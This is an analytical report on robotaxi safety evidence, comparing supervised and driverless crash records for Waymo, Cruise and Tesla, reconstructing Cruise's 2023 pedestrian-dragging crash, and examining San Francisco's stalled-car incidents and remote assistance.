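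By this measure, Waymo probably had somewhat more blameworthy minor crashes per mile without safety drivers. But Jang notes that every software release changes the risk, so the later driverless miles came from a different system than the earlier supervised ones. Better software may have made up for some of the safety lost when the drivers were removed.

The first row of the table shows that Waymo's employees had 13 times as many property damage claims per mile when they drove by hand as when they supervised the system. The comparison is loose because they drove by hand to collect data, perhaps on streets that were still fairly new to the system. Yet the system and the person together did better than either alone, as one would expect if each caught some of the other's mistakes. In that case, a good supervised record doesn't show that the system drove well alone, or that the safety driver was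 mainly responsible for the record.

### How the federal files label a missing driver

No other company has published claims data like this, so comparisons across companies depend on the federal crash reports. In the field for who was operating the car, Waymo entered "None" when nobody was at the wheel, while Cruise entered "Remote". *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the insurers' count of Waymo's crashes, found that every "None" crash in its sample was Waymo's and every "Remote" crash was Cruise's. Waymo also used remote staff, so the labels don't reflect a simple difference in how the two fleets ran.

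An analyst who filters for "None" will therefore miss Cruise's driverless crashes. Using data from 2021 to 2024, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this filter returned 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's. Adding the remote category raised the total to 576, including 121 from other companies. However, the form doesn't distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, so the broader filter may include crashes of cars that people were driving remotely.

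Since the files contain no mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types, rather than crash rates, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model assigned each crash a type based on the company's account. Among driverless crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck.

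These findings can't show whether crash rates rose when the safety driver left, because the mix of crash types would have stayed the same even if every type had become twice as common.

The counts in Teoh and colleagues do allow a limited before-and-after comparison of crash severity. They judged 37% of Cruise's 112 driverless crashes to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 31% of its 29 other crashes, nearly all of which were presumably supervised. For Waymo, the figures were 17% of 372 driverless crashes and 22% of the other 116. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Cruise's crashes were more often serious than Waymo's with or without a safety driver, which again suggests that much of the difference between the companies existed before the safety drivers were removed.

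Even crash severity is hard to compare, because driverless cars can be empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, compared with 3% of supervised ones. Among the more serious driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied car and 14% of those with an empty one. Removing the safety driver also removes a person who might be injured, so a company's injury rate can fall even if its cars hit things just as often.

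Using tows to measure crash severity would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making driverless operation look more dangerous than it was. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated car was usually stationary when it was hit, so damage doesn't explain the difference. Companies tow a car that can't continue on its own, even if the damage is minor.

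### Tesla's monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor. The monitors could stop the car with what TechSpot calls a kill switch, but they couldn't easily steer it. They could therefore prevent only some crashes, so even this part of Tesla's record isn't equivalent to Waymo's or Cruise's supervised testing.

Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers crashes through mid-January. Tesla initially reported that the first crash, in July 2025, caused only property damage, but later filed a revised report. According to Fortune (2026), the cars had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is about one per 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million, with an interval from 9.6 to 29 per million.

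The estimate is poorly supported. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that the 800,000-mile figure is extrapolated from mileage in Tesla's earnings report. The figure also covers only paid miles, but a robotaxi can crash while driving empty to its next passenger. Leaving out the unpaid miles would make the crash rate look too high.

The crash rate also changed a lot while the monitors were still aboard. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes from July to November 2025, about 13 per million paid miles. The other five crashes in Fortune's count happened in December and January, over an estimated 100,000 miles, or 50 per million. If Tesla had removed the monitors that winter, the removal would have appeared to cause this increase.

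In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides without a monitor. Electrek (2026) reported that by mid-March the company had about 35 cars in Austin, but only one at a time was running unsupervised, in a small part of the service area. Electrek argued that monitors were presumably preventing crashes, so the system alone must be worse than its record with monitors. That is plausible, but Tesla has published nothing like Waymo's replays, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse.

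A single car also provides little evidence about safety. If it drove 150 miles a day at Tesla's earlier crash rate, it would crash once a year on average. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's blog post, lists 17 incidents through March 2026, all with a monitor aboard. One would expect no unsupervised crashes in so few miles.

The filings for that summer include crashes of cars without safety monitors. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two between mid-June and mid-July. In both, another driver hit an empty, stationary Tesla. The headline is fair about who caused them, but the month's record can't be turned into a crash rate because Tesla did not say how far its unsupervised cars had driven.

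Crashes that happen while a remote employee is steering further complicate the comparison, because they count as neither supervised nor driverless. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported four more Tesla filings in July, one of which Tesla classified as a collision involving a remote operator. In November, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest reports and argued that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven.

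The newest figures combine driverless and supervised crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of service with the Cybercab, a car that Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, breaks the eight crashes down. Four happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver aboard. Counting all eight as driverless would double the driverless total and wrongly include both injury crashes. The breakdown also doesn't show that the Cybercab is safer without a driver, because the test drivers were doing faster and riskier driving.

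For most of this period, outsiders couldn't sort the crashes for themselves. DSHR's Blog says Tesla used federal confidentiality provisions to withhold its accounts of its crashes, while Waymo, Zoox and others published theirs. That has begun to change. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a summary of a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a car with two riders hit a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone and one rider reported seeking medical care.

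Tesla's rate can't be reliably compared with the San Francisco figures either. The federal reporting threshold rose in June 2025, just as Tesla's service was starting, so its rate of 17.5 per million would probably have been higher under the earlier rule, which applied to the driverless crashes Chen and Shladover studied. The two services also ran in different cities.

A sound comparison would need Tesla's crashes and miles with and without monitors, from the same months and streets. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require every company to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, which would supply most of this data. If Tesla's crash rate doubled without monitors, 800,000 driverless miles would produce about 28 crashes, compared with 14 over the same distance with monitors. That difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Thirty-five cars driving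 150 miles a day would cover that distance in about five months.

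## Could supervised testing have revealed the fault behind Cruise's pedestrian dragging?

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street in downtown San Francisco when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, which had nobody aboard, ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet farther with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

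Supervised testing rarely shows what a car does after it hits someone, because a safety driver would normally take control. Cruise's driverless cars already crashed far more often per mile than Waymo's, but a crash rate doesn't show that either.

The most detailed account comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the car's behavior, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators. Cruise hired both firms and supplied Exponent's data. It also blacked out much of the engineering report, even the number of cameras on the car, which Smith complained about in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines and drew his own conclusions, which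 are much more critical of the car than Exponent's.

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel because of how it briefed regulators the day after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefing, the law firm found, but Cruise's staff played a video over a poor internet connection and didn't point the dragging out. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted it too, so for a month the federal crash record described only a collision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and by January the Justice Department was among those investigating, Carrier Management (2024) reported. Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators, but Smith argues that Cruise knowingly misled the public. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and it paid the woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited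 in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). By January 2025 Cruise had stopped operating altogether, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The robotaxi and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. Both set off when the light turned green. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

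| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the robotaxi's lane | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She crosses into the Nissan's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops there, with oncoming traffic blocking her way | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
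| −0.25 | The robotaxi's system commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull forward, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The movement after it lasted seven seconds, at an average of only about 2 mph.

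### How the car came to move again

The system had tracked the woman for half a minute before the crash. By 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But when it planned the robotaxi's route, it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. Exponent found that the system did not consider that they might hit each other, so it had no basis for predicting that the woman might end up back in the robotaxi's lane.

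Koopman also objects that the robotaxi had sped up by 8 mph a few seconds earlier, while the woman was walking across its lane. It did so because the system correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. He considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules for drivers approaching a crosswalk. The rule he quotes tells drivers to slow down or take "any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian, so it may not forbid accelerating.

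After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's system lost track of her. It classified her correctly only now and then as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead, but by then it could slow by only half a mile per hour before impact. In Tempe, the software had lost the pedestrian's history because it kept changing her label, whereas this woman was moving in a way that the tracking software couldn't follow.

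The next failure was more unusual and involved the collision detection subsystem in Cruise's cars. The subsystem estimated how severe an impact was and which side of the car had been hit, then selected a response. After some collisions, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. After others, it made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get out of traffic.

The subsystem determined where an impact had happened from the position of the tracked object just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close to the bumper that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, could detect only one raised leg, bent outward towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore located her beside the car, recorded a side impact and made the car pull over. Exponent identified this mistake as the root cause of the dragging.

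The car pulled over because the subsystem lacked the pedestrian's correct position, not because it failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. After a collision, the subsystem treated anything other than a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it would have responded the same way if it had labeled her correctly.

Even after that mistake, the car might not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to take it. But Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Exponent called the map error a contributing factor. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors, and that a car shouldn't need a perfect map to avoid driving with a person underneath it.

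The car also began to pull over without human approval, 1.83 seconds after impact. A remote assistance center in Arizona connected within about five seconds, while the car was still moving. One operator there later recalled seeing the woman on the hood and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Cruise told the DMV that remote assistance gave no input until the car had stopped.

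The car stopped because the system interpreted a mismatch in wheel rotation as a fault in the car, not because it had found the woman. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel no longer turned at the same rate as the others. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, and the system briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them. Without the mismatch, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

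Exponent found no broken sensors, failed computers or software faults that could have contributed. The car pulled over as it was designed to do after a side impact, so a test for malfunctions could have found nothing wrong.

### The late braking was a visible kind of failure

If a safety driver had been in the car and had braked soon after the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi would have stopped short of her and Cruise would have had no crash to report. But Cruise could still have examined the takeover. In a simulated replay like Waymo's, without the driver's intervention, the car would have hit the woman a second or two later at more than 18 mph.

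Engineers could have learned a lot from that. The system took about half a second to command braking after the pedestrian landed in the car's lane. Koopman is right that the car could physically have avoided her, but Exponent calculated that it could have done so only by starting to brake the moment she landed, when it was 21.5 feet from the point of impact.

Cruise's car had a better opportunity to brake in the 2.1 seconds between the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and her landing. By the same calculation, braking at any point in that interval would have stopped the car in time. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion could be true only if the system had reacted very late. In a blog post accompanying the reports, Cruise went further and said its car had "unavoidably"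 struck her.

A replay would have found the late braking only if the simulator had reproduced what the sensors could detect. If engineers had given the driving software the woman's true position at every moment, it would have tracked her easily and might have braked sooner than the real car did.

The replay would also have ended before the pull-over if Cruise had stopped it at the first impact, as Waymo did with its own replays. Cruise would then have counted a collision with a pedestrian, probably a serious one.

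### Could a safety driver have prevented the dragging?

Koopman thinks so. He writes that a safety driver "could have prevented the pedestrian dragging" and might have prevented the first impact as well. He gives no reaction times to support this, but Exponent's report cites published research showing that attentive drivers respond to a hazard they expect in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to an unexpected hazard at night in about 2 to 3 seconds.

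The table applies those times to the crash. A driver had to brake by −0.78 seconds to avoid hitting the woman, and had to be pressing the brake by 1.83 seconds to prevent the dragging entirely.

| What the driver reacts to | When it happens | Assumed reaction time | Driver brakes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman stops in front of the Nissan | −4.7 s | 2.0 to 3.0 s | −2.7 to −1.7 s |
| The Nissan hits her | −2.9 s | 2.0 to 3.0 s | −0.9 to 0.1 s |
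| She lands in the robotaxi's lane | −0.78 s | 1.1 to 1.6 s | 0.3 to 0.8 s |
| The robotaxi hits her | 0 s | 2.0 to 3.0 s | 2.0 to 3.0 s |
| The robotaxi moves again | 1.83 s | 2.0 to 3.0 s | 3.8 to 4.8 s |

The car restarted a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too quickly for anyone to react. But a driver who responded to the Nissan's impact, or to the woman landing in the lane, would have been braking at least a second before the car moved again.

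A safety driver who noticed nothing until the robotaxi hit the pedestrian would have braked 0.2 to 1.2 seconds after the car started moving again. A driver who reacted only to the restart would have braked two to three seconds into the seven seconds of movement. At its average speed, the car would have dragged her roughly 6 to 9 feet by then instead of 20, although its speed varied and it could have covered more of the distance early on.

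Koopman's claim about the dragging is therefore well supported for a driver who was paying attention. Exponent, writing about drivers in general, similarly said that an alert person would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. But safety drivers are not always alert. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking down until about a second before the crash.

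It is less clear whether a safety driver could have avoided the first impact. Exponent thought that a reasonable driver probably couldn't have. It added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to the driver's reaction time, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, which is longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But this overstates the time needed, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, the driver had 2.1 seconds to react. The drivers with the quickest reaction times in Exponent's range would have just avoided hitting her, and the rest would have hit her at a lower speed or before they started braking.

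A safety driver who grew worried when the woman stopped in front of the Nissan would have had almost four seconds to react, which is plenty. But she had already left the robotaxi's lane, so the driver might not have seen her as a hazard to it. Koopman reasonably suggests that a driver might have slowed down at this point, but reaction times can't confirm that.

Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. Keeping them would probably have prevented the dragging, but Cruise still wouldn't have discovered the fault, because the driver's foot on the brake would have stopped the car from pulling away.

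### A situation that supervised cars seldom reach

Supervised testing could have revealed the fault only if a car hit a person and located the impact incorrectly, and the safety driver then did nothing for almost two seconds. The last condition was always met in driverless operation because there was no safety driver.

Even if a safety driver fails to prevent a contact, holding the car in place afterwards can still hide the fault. The record would include the collision but no sign that the car would have moved again. This is a more extreme form of censoring than a prevented contact, whose outcome a replay can estimate.

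More supervised miles would hardly have helped reveal the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the subsystem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company that drove the 50,000 supervised miles California now requires would have at most a 0.5% chance of encountering such a collision, even if its safety drivers never intervened. If the drivers kept the car still after 99 out of every 100 such collisions, the failure would be visible only once every 1 billion to 10 billion miles.

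Supervised testing could have supplied some indirect evidence. When another vehicle bumped a test car, the software could have recorded the response it would have chosen, even if the safety driver had already taken over. Engineers could then have compared the recorded point of impact with the dents. Given how often Cruise's supervised cars had crashed in earlier years, later testing would probably have produced some crashes to examine. Most crashes of test cars involve other vehicles, so they would have revealed little about a person lying against the bumper, but they might have shown that the software sometimes confused the front of the car with its side.

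The recall covered only the driverless version of Cruise's software. That makes sense legally and practically, since the pull-over was dangerous mainly when nobody was there to stop it. It also means that the same code could look safe through years of supervised testing and become defective once the safety driver left.

### Was the event too rare to foresee?

The day after the crash, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called it extremely rare and an "edge case". Engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data didn't justify it.

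There is a serious case for treating the crash as unforeseeable. For it to happen, a pedestrian had to cross against the signal and stop in the next lane, and a driver had to hit her without braking and throw her into the robotaxi's path. She also had to land low on the ground with one leg raised, on a street where the map had an error. Cruise's deputy general counsel told colleagues it wasn't reasonable to expect the woman to flip over the neighboring car and land in the robotaxi's lane. Dan Luu, who transcribed the messages that Quinn Emanuel's report reproduced as images, says staff complained after meeting with the DMV that its officials asked "insane hypotheticals".

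Cruise's later analysis also supports the claim that it was rare. The company spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, partly because such circumstances were uncommon. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had driven more than five million miles, and this was its first pedestrian injury. One event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, a range that includes all of Cruise's estimate.

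The injury history is less certain than it sounds. NHTSA reviewed reports that Cruise had identified and found five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injury. Some of the collisions may have happened after October 2023, or Cruise may have counted injuries differently.

An event that is rare per mile can still be almost certain to happen to a large fleet. Over the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had completed by June 2026, Cruise's estimated rate would produce between 3 and 27 such collisions. A company that planned to put thousands of cars on the road should have expected some.

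Cruise also didn't need to foresee the whole sequence of events, contrary to the argument from rarity. The company said in its recall report that the problem could arise whenever one of its cars hit someone who was low down in front of it. That could happen without a second vehicle, for example if a cyclist had fallen off or a person had collapsed in the road.

An engineer could therefore have started with the danger that a car that moves after hitting a person may have that person underneath it, however they got there. Once a team has recorded this hazard, it can look for any software mistake that might allow the car to move. Koopman similarly warns developers against letting their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable replace methodical safety engineering.

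### Testing the response without waiting for a crash

Cruise could have tested its post-collision software with a crash-test dummy on a closed track. Engineers could have placed the dummy at different points around the bumper, upright and lying down, and let a driverless car run into it at low speed. The car would have passed only if, after stopping, it did not move again until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath.

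Engineers could have tested many more combinations of speed, posture and position in simulation. Cruise's records later yielded 1,113 reports involving conflicts with pedestrians. Engineers could have taken real encounters of this kind, altered them so that the car hit the person, and watched what the software did over the next ten seconds.

As with a replay, the result of a simulation would have depended on its details. The subsystem failed because the tracking software gave it the wrong position for the pedestrian. If the simulator had supplied the right position, the subsystem would have recognized a frontal impact and kept the car still, and Cruise would have counted the test as a success. To find the fault, engineers would have had to simulate the lidar's poor view of someone close to the bumper or deliberately feed the subsystem wrong positions. They could also have deliberately introduced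 map errors.

Cruise evidently could simulate real events. According to Luu's notes, Vogt suggested on the morning after the crash that Cruise simulate what one of its cars would have done in the Nissan's place. He thought the result "might be quite powerful", and West suspected that the car would have stopped without hitting the woman. Such a simulation could support Cruise's case against the human driver, but it could not explain why Cruise's own car had moved.

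After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations of its post-collision response and had a software fix within a month. This is good evidence that the fault could be found without driving on public roads, but weaker evidence that Cruise would have found it beforehand, because its engineers now had a recording of the failure and knew where to look. A test that always stood the dummy in front of the car would probably have missed it.

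Still, Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions. Unlike an encounter with a strange object on the road, this was a maneuver the company knew its cars would make with nobody aboard to stop them. That alone was reason to test it separately, and the long record of supervised driving was no substitute for such tests.

### What the recall changed

On November 2, 2023, Cruise submitted a recall report covering 950 units of its driverless software, produced between October 2021 and October 2023. The official filing, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), followed five days later. No cars had to go back to a dealer, because Cruise or General Motors owned them all and the remedy was a software update to the collision detection subsystem.

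Cruise said that with the update, its car would have remained stationary on October 2. It didn't say whether the new software located impacts better or kept the car stopped after more kinds of collision. The second approach would protect better against unfamiliar mistakes, because the car could misjudge the impact and still not move.

Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in its driverless fleet before restarting service. This is the usual order, and supervised driving could have shown whether the update caused new problems, such as cars failing to move after harmless bumps. But it could hardly have shown that the update worked after a collision with a pedestrian, for the same reason that it hadn't exposed the original fault.

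The recall also did not address two earlier failures, the system's inability to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the woman and the half-second delay before the robotaxi braked. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians generally. It closed the case in January 2025 without answering that question, noting that the recall addressed the behavior after a collision and that no Cruise system remained on public roads.

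Koopman proposes a simpler safeguard than better impact detection. A car that has hit someone would wait briefly for remote assistance. On October 2, the car would have stood still for a few more seconds until the operators connected. They might have misjudged the situation too. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise's remote assistance team had characterized the crash as a minor collision, although the wording in the notes that Luu transcribed is only "detected as a minor collision", which could refer to the car's software. But the operators would at least have had a chance to look before the car moved again.

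A robotaxi that stops and waits can block a lane. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded cars encouraged Cruise to make them clear the road on their own.

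## Why did stalled cars become a public problem only without a driver?

By the time of the dragging, San Franciscans had been calling 911 about stranded robotaxis for more than a year. Most of these cars had stopped without hitting anything, because they were designed to stop when they met a situation they couldn't handle.

A car with a safety driver may stop in the same place as a driverless one, but the driver can take the wheel and move off within seconds. People behind may not notice, and the log shows at most one more routine takeover. A company could argue that California's old disengagement rule didn't cover the takeover, since nothing had broken and nobody was in danger.

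A stalled driverless car stays put until its software finds a way forward, a remote assistant suggests one, or an employee arrives to drive it away. Remote staff at Waymo and Cruise could not steer the cars. A Waymo manager explained at a hearing in August 2023 that the signal delay can be too long for a distant person to brake in time (CPUC, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2023). A stop that a safety driver would have ended in ten seconds can therefore last ten minutes, perhaps with a bus or a fire engine waiting behind.

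### What San Francisco recorded

The city's transport agency, SFMTA, set out the early evidence in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), which opposed Cruise's request to expand its service. In late May 2022, managers at the city's emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking lanes. By the end of December, the city had logged 92 separate incidents, most of them involving Cruise. Some lasted several traffic light cycles and others lasted hours. In 15% of cases, callers saw several Cruise cars stuck in the same place.

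Companies didn't have to report unplanned stops, so the city relied on reports from the public. Its database drew on 911, the non-emergency line 311 and social media, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. It misses stops that nobody sees, and most of the stops it did record happened at night. It probably also overrepresents busy streets, where a stopped car annoys more people. That may partly explain why 88% of the 92 incidents were on streets with public transit.

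On September 23, 2022, five Cruise cars stopped on Mission Street, two of them in the bus lane and one across the center line. A bus with 45 riders could not get around them for at least 13 minutes. A week later a Cruise car narrowly missed a light rail train with about 140 people aboard, then blocked the tracks in both directions for seven minutes. SFMTA pointed out that a human driver who made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train pass.

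With no safety driver to wake them, sleeping passengers could set off an emergency response. Three times in December 2022, riders didn't respond to Cruise's remote staff, and 911 dispatchers sent police and firefighters, who found the riders asleep.

The fire department kept its own list, which had 55 written reports of interference by August 2023, most of them from May onwards, according to Mission Local (2023). Firefighters filed them on a form headed "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when the department renamed it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Cars had stopped outside fire stations, blocked engines on their way to calls, and driven into fire scenes. In January 2023, firefighters broke a Cruise car's window to stop it from running over their hoses.

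### Why the companies counted far fewer

At the August 2023 hearing, three days before the utilities commission voted on expanding both services, the companies gave their own figures.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | May 29 to December 31, 2022 | Reported unplanned stops in traffic lanes | 92 |
| City | Driverless launch to August 2023 | Reported stops, erratic or illegal driving, and interference | almost 600 |
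| Fire department | To August 7, 2023 | Written reports of interference | 55 |
| Cruise | January 1 to July 18, 2023 | Stuck cars that needed a visit from staff | 177 |
| Waymo | January 1 to June 30, 2023 | Retrievals on passenger trips, from places where other road users wouldn't expect a stopped car | 58 |

Cruise said that only two of its 177 cases involved the city's first responders, and that the responders got around the car both times. Waymo found four cases with first responders present. These figures are far below the fire department's 55 because the two sides were counting different events. Julia Friedlander of the city's transport agency said that officials had recently discussed with the companies a handful of the incidents that worried the city, and that the companies had classed none of them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition.

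If a car blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives off with remote help, nobody has to retrieve it, so the incident isn't included in the company's total. Cruise's broader search of its records gives some idea of how often this could have happened. Its cars met emergency scenes 168,000 times in those months and got through 98% to 99% of them unaided. In the other roughly 1,700 to 3,400 encounters, or 8 to 17 a day, the car needed a person's help. Remote staff resolved all but 17 of these encounters. Many of the delays were probably trivial, but the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission that a fire can double in size in a minute.

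Cruise mainly replied that incident counts mean little without mileage. Its 177 retrievals came from almost 2.1 million driverless miles in the city, or one per 11,500 miles, and none had harmed a passenger. It also argued that cars often stop for good reasons. Waymo said its retrievals took about ten minutes on average and that its latest software would have avoided most of them. The mileage objection is fair, but the city could not have calculated a rate on its own because both companies had blacked out their mileage in public filings. SFCTA (2023) later compared more than 600 reported incidents with about four million driverless miles by the two companies, a rate of one per 6,700 miles.

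The two sides also disagreed about the trend. Cruise said its retrieval rate had fallen to one per 30,000 miles in June 2023, while the city received more reports that month than in any previous month. Both could be true if the cars were driving more and residents had become more willing to complain.

In January, SFMTA had proposed a better measure, the total minutes of blocked lane per driverless mile. As the city understood Cruise's testimony, its cases took an average of 14 minutes each, or about 41 hours in total. If a safety driver could have cleared each one in 15 seconds, the total would have been about 45 minutes. The driverless total may be higher than 41 hours. In *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (2023), SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning objected that Cruise hadn't explained whether it counted from when the car stopped or only from when staff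 decided to fetch it.

### Stuck cars and reported takeovers

In 2021, Cruise reported one disengagement per 42,202 miles of supervised testing in California. Two years later, its driverless cars needed staff to retrieve them almost four times as often, about once every 11,500 miles. If the supervised cars had got stuck at that rate, their safety drivers would have dealt with about 73 cases in 2021, yet Cruise reported 20 disengagements of all kinds.

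The causes Cruise listed explain much of the difference. Cruise attributed 54% of the retrievals to product problems, such as faults with tablets, windows and doors. Another 22% involved the public, including people who slashed tires or broke windows. In 17%, remote staff had told the car to stop when it didn't need to, and in 7% the car had lost its connection to Cruise's systems. A safety driver can get out and shut a door that is ajar, and no one would call that a disengagement. People are also probably less inclined to attack a car with someone sitting in it.

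Waymo's 2020 readiness framework already included the ability to complete trips without a driver, so SFMTA was overstating when it wrote that no one had anticipated the blockages. But nobody had published a figure that the city could have used to predict them.

### North Beach and the fire truck

On August 10, 2023, the commission approved the expansion. The next day, ten Cruise cars stopped on three streets in North Beach, a neighborhood where many streets are too narrow for traffic to get past a stopped car. Cruise said the cars had trouble reaching their remote staff because a music festival, more than four miles away, was using up the network's bandwidth.

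Six days later, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at Polk and Turk Streets, and the car's passenger went to the hospital. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reported that the truck had its lights and siren on. Cruise said that buildings hid the truck until it was close and that the truck was in the oncoming lane after passing a red light, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The car recognized the danger and braked. The state DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day, KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reported.

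Ten days before the collision, a Cruise manager had told the commission that when its cars detected a siren but not the vehicle, they stopped before the next intersection, which was the right response in this situation. Supervised testing could have caught this failure, unlike a stall. A safety driver who heard the siren would probably have braked, and a simulated replay without the driver might have ended in a collision, provided that the simulator reproduced the siren as well as the view.

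### How much help did the cars need?

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. According to Gizmodo, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in an online forum that the cars had remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas, and the company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Vogt also objected that the newspaper's figure counted every session a car started, even if the car didn't end up needing help, according to Teslarati. *Shocker*, in The Truth About Cars, reported that Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

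Cruise's own range of four to five miles falls within the newspaper's, so its dispute was mainly about what the figure meant. Although these numbers don't show that people were really driving the cars, they do show that the service depended on a staffed call center and a working phone network. Both matter much less when there is a safety driver.

There are no comparable figures for today's fleets. In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their cars. All seven refused to say, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Several did give the connection delay, which was at most half a second. This delay affects the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show how long a car waits when all the remote staff are busy.

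### Why a few test cars cannot overload the staff

A hypothetical fleet of 300 cars with 15 assistants would be about the size of Cruise's night fleet in San Francisco in 2023 at its leanest staffing. If each car needs help 3% of the time and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the cars make about 18 requests a minute on an ordinary night, fewer than the 30 the assistants can answer.

Then a power failure darkens the traffic lights, and each car now needs help after every five minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would make about 55 requests a minute, but the staff can still answer only 30, so each of the 300 cars gets one answer every ten minutes. In those ten minutes, a car drives for five, waits in the queue for four and a half and spends half a minute with an assistant, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

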